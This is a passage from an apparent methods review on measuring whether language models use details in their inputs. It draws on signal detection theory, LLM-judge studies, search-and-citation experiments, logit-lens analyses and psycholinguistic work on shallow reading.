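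Refusals cause a similar problem. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, put invented facts into long texts based on Balzac's novels, then asked models about facts that were in the texts and facts that weren't. When ChatGPT-5-mini had inputs at its 272,000-token limit, telling it not to make anything up raised its faithfulness from 73 to 90 percent but lowered its accuracy on facts stated in the text from 89 to 72 percent, because it declined to answer many questions that it could have answered. A model that refused every question would score 100 percent for faithfulness, an effect they call faithfulness masking. But the same instruction lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 by less than one point, while raising its average faithfulness from 86.7 to 91.2 percent. Testers can expose masking by reporting results for passages that contain the answer alongside results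 for passages that don't, as Zhang and colleagues did with their paired passages.

### Model judges and missing facts

Thousands of replies are too many for people to mark, so testers often use a second model as a judge. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested such judges on notes of medical consultations. They checked each note against a transcript, then made a copy with a single error. In 293 of the 495 pairs the error was a missing fact, and in the other 202 it was an added or altered one.

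Fox and colleagues measured how often a judge rated the flawed copy below the intact note, counting ties as half, so a judge that guessed would score 0.5. Eight judge designs, all using the same model, scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts and between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing ones. Fox and colleagues think the judges did worse on missing facts because an omission, unlike an added fact, leaves no text in the note to check. Fu and colleagues found a similar result when models had to list the lines missing from a document.

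The judges improved when they had a list of facts to look for. On 151 pairs that the researchers had set aside, a judge that gave each note a single overall score reached 0.570 on missing facts. Adding a list of the transcript's facts to its prompt raised this to 0.634. When the judge instead had to mark each fact on a similar list as present or absent, it reached 0.786. The list accounts for about a third of the improvement, and the separate verdicts for the rest. More reasoning raised the judge without a list to 0.670, a smaller gain than from marking each fact.

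The comparison could favour this remedy, because the researchers had also built their test from lists of facts. But a separate method with its own prompts and list scored 0.801 on the same pairs, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on one particular list.

Even the two better methods missed most omissions when given one note at a time, as they would be in practice. One flagged 24.6 percent of the notes that lacked a fact and 2.7 percent of the intact ones, and the other flagged 36.9 percent and 6.2 percent. Both failed almost completely when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note in different words, though such a note arguably still contains the fact.

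A tester who has edited a passage knows which fact to look for, and can ask the judge about that fact rather than whether the reply is faithful. For example, the tester can give the judge the question and the reply, and ask whether the reply puts the bottle in the refrigerator, the freezer, the cupboard, more than one of these, or nowhere. Judges can be reliable at this kind of task. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's judge, which had an answer key, agreed with a person on 59 of 60 replies.

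Simple text matching is riskier. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) used a program to compare replies with lists of accepted answers. A manual check of 1,200 of the program's decisions found a missed-match rate of 30.1 percent, mostly because a list lacked an acceptable variant or the reply was wordy. With the clinic notice, a search for "freezer" would also accept the wrong answer "in the refrigerator, not the freezer".

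### Following a detail and commenting on it

The scheme proposed here records whether a model uses an altered detail separately from whether it remarks on it, because a model can do either without the other. For the notice with "freezer", it would mark replies as follows.

| Reply | Follows the notice? | Comments on the detail? |
|---|---|---|
| In the freezer. | Yes | No |
| In the freezer, which is unusual for eye drops. | Yes | Yes |
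| "Freezer" is probably a mistake for "refrigerator". | No, but reports the detail | Yes |
| In the refrigerator. | No | No |
| The notice gives no place. | No | No |

In the first reply, the model correctly changes its answer without comment. This shows that it used the word, which is all the definition of shallow reading requires, but not whether it treated the word as odd. The second and third replies count as spontaneous detection, because the model comments without being told to look for errors. Only the fourth reply is a clear miss. The fifth is a different kind of failure, which the tester should count separately.

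In detection on request, the model reports an error after the tester has asked it to look for one. The instruction proposed for the clinic notice includes a request to point out conflicts, so a model that then reports the contradiction has detected it on request. To measure spontaneous detection, the tester has to leave that request out.

Testers need to measure the two kinds of detection in separate conversations, because asking about errors can prompt a false claim to have noticed one, as may have happened in Barton and Sanford's interviews. A model also still has the notice in its input when the tester asks. If it then reports the contradiction, it can find the error when asked to look, but it may not have found it while answering.

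### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory measures sensitivity and response bias separately by comparing a model's reports of errors in altered and intact passages.

The hit rate H is the share of altered passages in which the model reports an error. The false-alarm rate F is the share of intact passages in which it does so. The function z turns each rate into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas for sensitivity, d′, and response bias, c:

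d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A d′ of 0 means that the model reports an error as often for intact passages as for altered ones. A positive c means that it is biased against reporting errors, and a negative c means that it is biased toward reporting them.

Suppose a model reads contradictory and intact notices, first with a neutral instruction and then with a warning that some notices contain errors.

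| Instruction | Hits | False alarms | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60% | 10% | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 80% | 30% | 0.84 | −0.52 | 1.37 | −0.16 |

The warning raised the detection rate by 20 points, but c fell from 0.51 to −0.16 and d′ did not rise. The model became more likely to call any passage altered, but no better at telling altered passages from intact ones. The slight drop in d′ is not evidence that the warning made it worse at this, because with 100 passages of each kind, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.2, more than the difference between them. Plain accuracy would have shown no change, because with equal numbers of altered and intact passages it is 75 percent under both instructions.

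Similarly, when Fox and colleagues told a yes-or-no judge to check medical notes for missing information as well as unsupported claims, it flagged 40.3 percent of the notes that lacked a fact, up from 9.6 percent, and 31.8 percent of the intact notes, up from 8.9 percent. By the formulas above, c fell from 1.33 to 0.36, while d′ rose only from 0.04 to 0.23.

Two models with nearly the same accuracy can need opposite corrections. Dong and colleagues describe a test of whether models know when to use a tool. Accuracy was 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini, but gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it most of the time, often wrongly.

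Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, applied this analysis to distorted questions. People who only had to look for distortions had an average d′ of 1.62, compared with 1.70 for people who also had to answer the questions, a difference well within chance. These averages come from calculating d′ separately for each person. Calculating it from each group's overall rates instead gives 1.53 and 1.39, which would wrongly suggest that people detected distortions better when they didn't also have to answer. A tester should likewise calculate d′ for each model before averaging across models.

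The choice of measure can change the conclusion too. Capital letters improve sensitivity when it is measured with A′, which doesn't assume normal distributions, but not when it is measured with d′ (in one experiment, d′ was 2.34 without capitals and 2.23 with them). Publishing the hit and false-alarm rates lets readers try a different measure.

Current models may seldom or never object to an intact passage, and a false-alarm rate of zero makes z infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to each count of reports and 1 to each total number of passages. With no false alarms, the corrected rate is 0.5/201 (z = −2.81) for 200 intact passages and 0.5/51 (z = −2.33) for 50. The larger test therefore gives a d′ almost half a point higher, so models with no false alarms are comparable only if they read the same number of intact passages.

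The formula for d′ also assumes that a model's evidence varies as much for altered passages as for intact ones. Cacioli tested a similar assumption on three small open models by comparing their confidence in their right and wrong answers, and found unequal spread in all 42 conditions. A tester can't detect unequal spread from a single hit rate and false-alarm rate, but can ask the model how confident it is that a notice contains an error and calculate both rates at several levels of confidence.

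A tester can also check the measure by changing the bias on purpose. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this with models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It tells them that 20, 50 or 80 percent of the texts are by an AI. A tester could likewise tell models that different shares of the notices are faulty. If the measure works, c should change and d′ should stay about the same. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, is not a substitute, because Cacioli found that it changed sensitivity as well as bias.

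Some models seem reluctant only because they favor a particular word. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a tool was wise, then whether it was a mistake. Most remained reluctant to endorse the tool under either wording, but four had mainly been inclined to answer "no". Asking both whether a notice contains an error and whether it is free of errors would separate real reluctance from a preference for one word.

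Signal detection works better for reports of errors than for answers. Hardly any model will answer "in the freezer" when the notice has "refrigerator", so there are almost no false alarms to analyse. For answers, a simple percentage is enough, such as the share of altered passages for which the model still gives the intact passage's answer, or the misleading rate in RAG-Stress.

### Which questions to leave out

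A knowledge check can bias the results. Kamas and colleagues tested participants' knowledge after the distorted questions and analysed only the questions whose facts they knew, about four in five. But the distorted questions had affected what people said they knew. In another experiment from the same laboratory, people gave the wrong name in the later test 13.8 percent of the time if they had seen it in the question, and 2.7 percent if they had seen the right one. Excluding questions that people got wrong in the later test therefore removed some cases where they had known the fact and fallen for the illusion, so the published rates were too low.

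A tester can ask a model the closed-book question in a separate conversation, so that the altered passage can't influence the answer. The tester should ask more than once, because a single correct answer may be a lucky guess.

Comparing models is harder, because if each model's results cover only the questions it can answer from memory, the models are scored on different questions. For example, a test might have 500 questions about famous facts and 500 about obscure ones. When a passage contradicts a fact they know, two models both follow the passage 20 percent of the time for famous facts and 60 percent for obscure ones. The larger model knows all the famous facts and 400 of the obscure ones, so it follows the passage in 340 of 900 cases, or 38 percent. The smaller model knows all the famous facts but only 50 of the obscure ones, so it follows the passage in 130 of 550 cases, or 24 percent.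 The larger model looks more faithful to the passage only because it knows more of the obscure facts, for which both models follow the passage more often.

The scores in *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) raise the same difficulty. One covers only the questions that a model gets wrong from memory but right with the passage, and this set differs from model to model. A tester can also compare the models on the questions they all answer correctly from memory, where the two imaginary models would score the same. These questions will mostly be about famous facts, however, so each model's results on its own set are still worth reporting, along with the size of that set.

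Invented facts need no such exclusions. If a model still answers "in the refrigerator" after the tester has removed the detail, it is evidently guessing, but the tester can keep these passages and report them as a separate group. They are the best test of shallow reading, because a strong expectation makes it likely. The tester should set all the rules before seeing any results, and should count refusals and garbled replies rather than discard them.

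### Counting passages instead of runs

Models can answer the same question differently each time, so testers often run every question several times. But testers learn little from the extra runs about how a model would do on new passages. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated runs add. They gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, on all five runs for about 80 percent of the problems.

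They split the variance of a score into two parts:

variance = (B + W/R) / N

N is the number of problems and R the number of runs of each. B is how much the model's chance of success varies from problem to problem, and W is the average random variation between runs of the same problem. More runs reduce only W's contribution to the uncertainty, while more problems reduce the contributions of both B and W. For the median model, even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval, the range of plausible values for the true score, by only 14 percent. The reduction would probably be larger at a temperature above the 0.3 used in these runs.

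Treating the 495 runs with each prompt as independent made the confidence intervals for performance on new problems about half as wide as they should have been. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable. For a tester who cares only about the same 99 problems, treating the runs as independent instead makes the intervals about twice as wide as they should be.

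Repeated marking has the same limit. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model are worth only one or two independent ratings, so asking a judge ten times whether a reply mentions the freezer adds little.

The six versions of a notice are not independent either, because a notice that is hard in one version is likely to be hard in the others. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of reading tests, where several questions about one passage form a cluster. One way to allow for clusters is to resample whole notices, much as Fox and colleagues resampled whole consultations. If a test has 200 notices, a computer draws 200 of them at random, allowing repeats, and keeps every version and run of each. It then recalculates d′ and c. It repeats this several thousand times, and the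 middle 95 percent of the values for each measure form its confidence interval. To compare two instructions, the computer uses the same draw for both and records the difference in each measure.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that standard corrections for clusters understate the uncertainty when there are only a few clusters. They therefore work poorly if the notices come from only a few sources. Two hundred notices from four templates may provide little evidence about results on a fifth template.

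The simplest formula for a 95 percent confidence interval works poorly when errors are rare. If a model misses the detail in 4 of 200 passages, the formula gives an interval of 0.1 to 3.9 percent. If the model misses none, the interval has zero width, as if the model could never fail. The Wilson interval, which Fox and colleagues used for their rates, handles small counts better. It gives 0.8 to 5.0 percent for four misses in 200 and 0 to 1.9 percent for none.

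## Finding out why a detail was missed

A score shows how often a model misses a detail, but not why. Suppose a model searches a clinic's website for where to store Tavoradine. The correct answer in the clinic's notice is "freezer", but the model answers "in the refrigerator". It may never have opened the page. It may have had the whole notice in its input and made no use of the word. The word may have influenced the answer, but less than what the model learned about medicines in training. The model may have treated "freezer" as a mistake and corrected it without mentioning the change. Or its instructions may have allowed it to prefer its own knowledge to the notice.

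The table lists a proposed check for each explanation. Researchers have published versions of most of these checks, but no study seems to have used all five on the same errors.

| Explanation | Check | Result that favours it |
|---|---|---|
| The model never opened the page | Look at the log of opened pages, then put the page in the prompt | The log shows no visit, and the error disappears |
| The model did not take up the detail | In a new conversation, ask for the sentence about storage word for word | The model leaves out the place or writes "refrigerator" |
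| Stored knowledge outweighed the detail | Put a familiar drug and an invented one in the same notice | The error is more common with the familiar drug |
| The model silently corrected the detail | Keep the notice the same but describe its source as careful or careless | The error is more common with the careless source |
| The instruction allowed the model to ignore the detail | Tell the model to answer only from the notice | The error disappears |

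### Misreading or correction in people

Psychologists have a similar problem with *The mother gave the candle the daughter*. Someone who answers that the daughter received the candle may have read superficially, as the theory of good-enough processing holds, or may have worked out what the writer meant. The second explanation is rational inference, also called noisy-channel comprehension. Bader and Meng (2025), in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, describe a reader who weighs two probabilities:

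P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(intended) × P(intended → perceived)

P(intended) is the probability that a writer would produce a particular sentence, and P(intended → perceived) is the probability that a slip would turn that sentence into the one on the page. The reader chooses the sentence for which the product of these two probabilities is highest.

Suppose the clinic notice named a real drug that 95 percent of clinics keep in the refrigerator and 1 percent in the freezer, and that a writer who means "refrigerator" writes "freezer" once in 500 notices. The product is 0.95 × 0.002 = 0.0019 for "refrigerator" and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for "freezer", so the reader should take "freezer" literally. If the writer makes the slip once in 50 notices, the product for "refrigerator" rises to 0.019, and the reader should take "freezer" as a mistake for "refrigerator".

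The best evidence for this theory is that people misread a sentence more often when it could easily be a sensible sentence with a mistake in it. Bader and Meng tested German sentences that described absurd events, such as a bone eating a dachshund. People usually took the ordinary active and passive sentences literally. But in one experiment they answered only 53.9 percent of questions correctly when the object came first, as in *Den Dackel hat der Knochen gegessen*. Swapping "den" and "der" turns this into a sensible sentence with the usual word order. No change this small does the same for the active and passive sentences.

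A reader who took the first noun as the one who acts would also get this sentence wrong. But that rule would also make people misread *The dachshund was eaten by the bone*, and they usually understood German sentences of that kind. People also corrected more often when few of the experiment's sentences were absurd, presumably because a rare absurdity looks more like a mistake. A model that treats an odd passage as a test might likewise follow it more literally than it would in ordinary use.

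People also seem to know which slips are common. Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, asked about 220 people to correct sentences such as *The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed*. Participants could change "are" to "is" or "gift" to "gifts". Their choices depended partly on how likely each situation was. For example, when a sentence described one rug under several chairs, they rarely changed it to several rugs. Their choices also reflected the errors that speakers make. They mostly corrected the verb, which speakers get wrong more often than the noun, even though adding an "s" to "gift" is a smaller change.

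These participants knew they were looking for errors, so the study does not show whether people who miss an error corrected it without realising. Similarly, *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) extends rational inference to sentences like *More people have been to Russia than I have*, but a good fit to people's judgments does not show that they noticed a problem.

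Good-enough processing is most convincing as an explanation when readers notice nothing to correct. Many people who had named a burial place for the survivors were surprised when the interviewer pointed out the problem. According to *The Principle of Least Effort and Comprehension of Spoken Sentences*, listeners misinterpret implausible sentences more often than plausible ones, especially when the grammar is complex. Good-enough processing readily explains the effect of complexity, because complex grammar takes effort to analyse. Rational inference can explain part of it too, because complex structures are rarer, so readers should expect them less.

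Paape (2024), in *How do linguistic illusions arise?*, tried to separate the theories by asking people whether they understood a sentence and whether it was correct. A superficial reader should answer yes to both questions, while a reader who notices the error and works out the meaning should report understanding the sentence but call it incorrect.

The 355 participants judged six kinds of faulty sentence. For five of them, including *The mother gave the candle the daughter*, "understood but incorrect" was more common than "understood and correct". But for sentences such as *No test is too difficult to fail*, which resembles the one about head injuries, more than three quarters of the responses were "understood and correct". Each theory may therefore be right about different sentences. "Understood and correct" responses also tended to be faster, though not for every kind of sentence.

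The instructions probably encouraged corrections, because they warned people about mistakes and gave examples whose meaning was clear. The method also assumes that people know when they are correcting a sentence. Paape tested a model that allowed for unconscious corrections, and it predicted the responses and their timing less well. But this model simplified the theory, and Paape acknowledges that another version might do better.

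### When human errors arise

A wrong answer doesn't show that someone misread the sentence. Frances reviews three studies in which people seem to have analysed a sentence correctly but still answered wrongly.

In one of them, Qian, Garnsey and Christianson used longer versions of sentences such as *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods*. Brain responses at the point of revision were as strong before wrong answers as before right ones, and reading times there did not differ either. If readers had answered wrongly because they skipped the revision, they should have spent less time there before wrong answers.

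Slattery and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they read a sentence that began *After the bank manager telephoned David's father grew worried* and continued with him giving "himself" about five days to reply. Readers first take David's father to be the person the manager telephoned. In another version, "mother" replaced "father", so "himself" no longer matched. Readers slowed down at the mismatch, which suggests that they had correctly understood that David's parent was the one who grew worried.

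In a second experiment, people read a sentence that began *While Frank dried off the truck* and ended with a stray dog peeing on the truck. Readers slowed down at the next sentence, which described Frank drying himself, but not when the truck was replaced by grass, which nobody would dry. Apparently, readers kept the idea that Frank was drying the truck even after they had analysed the sentence correctly. *Error-Driven Retrieval in Agreement Attraction Rarely Leads to Misinterpretation* describes this as a failure to suppress the first interpretation. The matter is not settled, because *Online revision process in clause-boundary garden-path sentences* reports an experiment in which readers did not seem to have given the noun its correct role.

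In Bader and Meng's earlier study, people judged plausibility correctly but then got the roles wrong, which places the error later still. Errors also depend on the type of question. People often make mistakes when asked to name who did what, even with plausible passives, but these mistakes don't appear when they only have to answer yes or no. An experimenter who asks only one kind of question can therefore mistake a problem with answering for a problem with reading.

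### Pages that models never open

When a model searches the web, the tester can at least see which pages it opened. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, used this to study why models give outdated answers. They collected 225 facts from six areas, including drug labels, company results and sports transfers. All of the facts had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest reported training cutoff among the models they tested.

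The first tests used GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of three GPT-5.6 models, with its own web search. In one case, Luna was told the date, 8 August 2026, and asked whether Alex Chriss was chief executive of PayPal. It searched once, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

They then gave Luna and five open models the same ten search results for each fact. One model ran both with and without reasoning, which made seven configurations. The results always included a page with the current answer, and the models could open any available page. The table shows how often the models went wrong, by how much of the results they read.

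| What the model did | Outdated answer | Citation that contradicts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page, used only the short excerpts (snippets) in the results | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Cited a page it had opened | 1.3% | 2.3% |

These figures are correlations, because the models chose when to open a page. Qwen3-8B, the least accurate model, opened no page in 76 percent of its searches, compared with 2.6 percent for GPT-OSS-120B, so the table partly reflects differences between models. The rates may also be higher in ordinary use, because most prompts required a fixed answer format. In a separate check without search, that requirement made Luna 17.5 percentage points less likely to endorse a false claim.

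A model that opens no page may still have seen the current answer in the snippets. In sports, 20.2 percent of the answers that open models gave from snippets alone were outdated. But the snippets named the player's new club for 34 of 47 facts and the old club for 33, so the models may have made many of these errors by choosing the old club when both were visible.

Walters and colleagues also tested models without making them find the page. They took 50 claims that an athlete still played for a former club and counted how often three models accepted them.

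| Model | No evidence | Search results | Athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

In all 14 cases where Gemma failed with search results, it had not opened any page. It made no errors when the page was in the prompt. This is consistent with Gemma failing because it hadn't read the page. But putting the page in the prompt also removes the other search results, some of which mention the old club, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of opening the page.

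Qwen still accepted the old club in 8 of 49 cases when it was given the page. It did so only once with no evidence, so a simple preference for stored knowledge explains these errors poorly. Without evidence, it may have answered "cannot verify", which the prompt allowed. The page itself may also have misled it, because an athlete's page usually lists former clubs.

When models gave outdated answers, they often cited a source that contained the correct information. On open questions where the researchers asked for sources, 27 of the 33 citations for outdated answers contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers.

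Reminding the models of the question helped somewhat. In a search, models see the question first and the pages afterward. Walters and colleagues reran 157 failed attempts to find the one outdated line in a list of facts, this time repeating the full prompt after each opened page. The models got 41 right, or 26 percent. They had access to the same pages as before, so at least some failures depended on how they used the evidence. However, the researchers reran only failures, and a few might have succeeded on a second attempt even without the reminder.

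### What happens between the layers

To study the failures that remain when the page is in the prompt, Walters and colleagues looked inside three models. A transformer builds its prediction of the next word over a series of layers. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the state at an intermediate layer directly into scores for possible words, skipping the remaining layers. They also used a newer method for the same purpose, the Jacobian lens.

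Each test used two prompts that began with a list of supposed facts about a player. The first line named the player's old club, which was Newcastle United for the footballer Anthony Gordon. One prompt also included the player's current Wikipedia page, which names Barcelona in Gordon's case. In the layers near the top of Qwen3-8B, adding Gordon's page raised the logit-lens score for Barcelona by 15.6 and lowered the score for Newcastle by 6.0, and Qwen answered "Barcelona".

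The next table shows the effect of adding the page, averaged over the upper third of the layers. Scores are comparable only within a model.

| Model | Final answer | Cases | Change for new club | Change for old club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | New club | 40 | +9.5 | −7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Old club | 13 | +3.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | New club | 23 | +2.3 | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Old club | 34 | +0.9 | −0.8 |
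| Gemma-4-31B | New club | 62 | +19.0 | −21.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Old club | 9 | +5.7 | −0.5 |

Even when a model answered with the old club, the page had raised the new club's score, so the detail had some effect. When Qwen and GPT-OSS failed, the new club ranked above the old one early in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the final layers. When Gemma failed, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

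These readings are correlational. They show that wrong answers are accompanied by the new club taking the lead and then losing it, but not that what happens in the final layers causes the error. Walters and colleagues acknowledge this and mention activation patching as a possible test, in which researchers copy part of the internal state from one run into another and see whether the answer changes. The readings are also imprecise because they track only the first token or so of a club's name. Near the final layer, they agreed with the model's answer about 85 percent of the time.

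Answers naming the old club also do not show that the model relied on its memory, because the prompt itself named the old club under the heading "Here is what you know". The page therefore contradicted another statement in the input as well as the model's memory. Running the same test without that line would show how much the model's memory contributes.

### Two meanings of reading

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It asked models for an answer and the numbers of the lines that support it, to distinguish answers that are only correct from those that also cite the right evidence.

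The main comparison used 50 questions that each required two to four facts from different news articles. In one condition, a search system chose ten excerpts from 609 articles. In the other, the model received every article with a needed fact, plus 20 irrelevant ones.

| Model | Correct with ten retrieved excerpts | Correct with all the needed articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 82% |
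| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 78% |

The search found at least one of the needed facts for 82 percent of questions, but all of them for only 19 percent, so models often lacked the evidence for a complete answer. The search also had to cover the whole collection, while the long inputs were guaranteed to include the right articles. Banerjee and colleagues therefore warn against treating the gap between the two conditions as a direct comparison of search with long inputs.

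A fairer comparison tested five models on the same 11 research papers, given either in full or as retrieved passages. The models still did better with the full papers, but by only 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the comparison used only 38 questions.

Banerjee and colleagues use "reading" to mean using evidence that is already in the prompt, while Walters and colleagues mainly use it to mean opening a page that a search has listed. If a model answers from a snippet and the current fact is only on the unopened page, Banerjee and colleagues would call this a retrieval failure, and Walters and colleagues would call it a failure to read. In the controlled experiment of Walters and colleagues, the search results always included the right page, so the errors could not have come from the search missing it. The two sets of findings are compatible. A tester should record separately whether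 the search listed the page, whether the model opened it, and whether the answer used it.

Banerjee and colleagues also found failures to use evidence. Even when given every article they needed, the three models got 14 to 22 percent of the questions wrong. In another test, the researchers hid two relevant sentences in a long text. Sonnet 4.5 cited the main one 64.6 percent of the time and the supporting one 21.4 percent, while GPT-5 cited both more than 95 percent of the time. A missing citation is only weak evidence that a model overlooked the supporting sentence, because that sentence agreed with common knowledge and a model that already knew the fact might not have needed it.

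They then made the supporting sentence contradict common knowledge, so that a model could no longer answer from memory. GLM-5.2's rate of correct answers with correct citations fell only from 73 to 70 percent, but the rates of several other models fell sharply. The title's claim that reading is not the bottleneck therefore applies to questions that need several documents, but not to evidence that contradicts what a model knows.

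Asking a model for citations can also change the behaviour a tester wants to measure. On inputs of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, asking for them raised the accuracy of some Claude and Gemini models by 9 to 19 percentage points. A test of how a model normally reads should include a condition that doesn't ask for citations.

### Separating the remaining causes

After confirming from the log that the notice was in the input, the tester has to find out whether the model read the word "freezer". If the model copies the sentence correctly in a new conversation, it can represent the word. This doesn't show that it used the word when answering the original question, because a request to copy directs it to the exact wording. If it writes "refrigerator" instead, that is stronger evidence of a problem, though the model could have taken "freezer" for a mistake and corrected it.

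Testing a model with a familiar drug can show whether stored knowledge affects its answer, but not whether memory overrode a word in the text or the model took the word for an error and corrected it. Under rational inference, the model makes that correction because of what it knows about the drug. Comparing close and distant substitutes doesn't help either. Where a reader expects "refrigerator", "freezer" is easier to overlook than "cupboard", but it is also a more likely writing mistake.

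The formula for rational inference suggests a better test. The tester can tell the model either that a pharmacist checked every word of the notice or that somebody transcribed it in a hurry from a bad recording. The notice, the question and the instruction to answer only from the notice stay the same. If the model corrects likely slips, it should answer "refrigerator" more often when told the notice is a hasty transcript. If the word had no effect on the answer, the description should make little difference. The description could also affect how much the model relies on the notice in general, so the tester should check that answers to questions about ordinary details stay the same.

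Testers can also adapt Paape's two questions. A model that answers "refrigerator" and reports a mistake in the notice has corrected it openly. A model that gives the same answer but reports no mistake may have missed the word or corrected it silently, and only the other checks can help determine which.

The instruction is the easiest cause to test, so the tester should check it before looking for more complicated ones. In RAG-Stress, a stricter instruction made all fifteen systems follow altered passages more often. Any error that disappears under a strict instruction reflects how the model was told to weigh the evidence.

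### How far the comparison with people holds

The main objection to comparing models with human readers is that people read superficially to save effort, while a standard transformer can't save effort on a word in its input. It processes "freezer" in every layer whether or not the question depends on that word. The model may give the word so little weight that it barely affects the answer, but this doesn't reduce the computation.

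Some results could still reflect limited capacity. A few of the models Emura and Sugawara tested relied more on plausibility when they also had to solve sums, though the changes to the prompt alone may explain this.

A model comes closest to human skimming when it answers without opening a page, because the text then never reaches it. Even then, it may not be skipping the page to save effort. Luna opened no page in 53.6 percent of its searches with its own search tool, but in only 9.9 percent with the researchers' tools. Whether it opens a page evidently depends heavily on the tools it uses and the results they return.

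Models resemble people in some of their internal processing. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, used the logit lens and a variant of it on 21 older open models to measure how expected each word was at different layers. They compared this with how long people took to read the word and how strongly their brains responded to it. Early layers tended to match quick measures, such as how long readers first look at a word, and later layers slower ones, such as the N400 brain response. The pattern did not hold in every dataset.

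The layer readings from Walters and colleagues partly resemble the results of the human garden-path experiments. In both cases a correct analysis seems to exist, yet people and the models, Qwen and GPT-OSS, still give the wrong answer. But a match between layers and average reading times does not show that the processes are the same. People form the wrong interpretation from the first words of the sentence and fail to discard it, whereas in these models the old club becomes more probable than the new one in the last steps of a single prediction.

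Rational inference applies to language models more easily than good-enough processing does, because its formula has no term for effort. It requires only that a reader has learned which sentences and which slips are likely, and language models learn from vast amounts of text containing both. Qian and Levy found that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could be used to estimate how likely the intended sentences were. Its estimates correlated with people's ratings (0.65), and using them instead of the ratings led to the same main conclusions.

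The results from Cai and colleagues also fit, since ChatGPT reinterpreted *The mother gave the candle the daughter* more often than *The mother gave the daughter to the candle*, as people do. A model could learn this pattern from its training text without estimating how likely a slip is. A model that did so should answer "refrigerator" equally often whether it is told that the notice came from a careful or a careless source.
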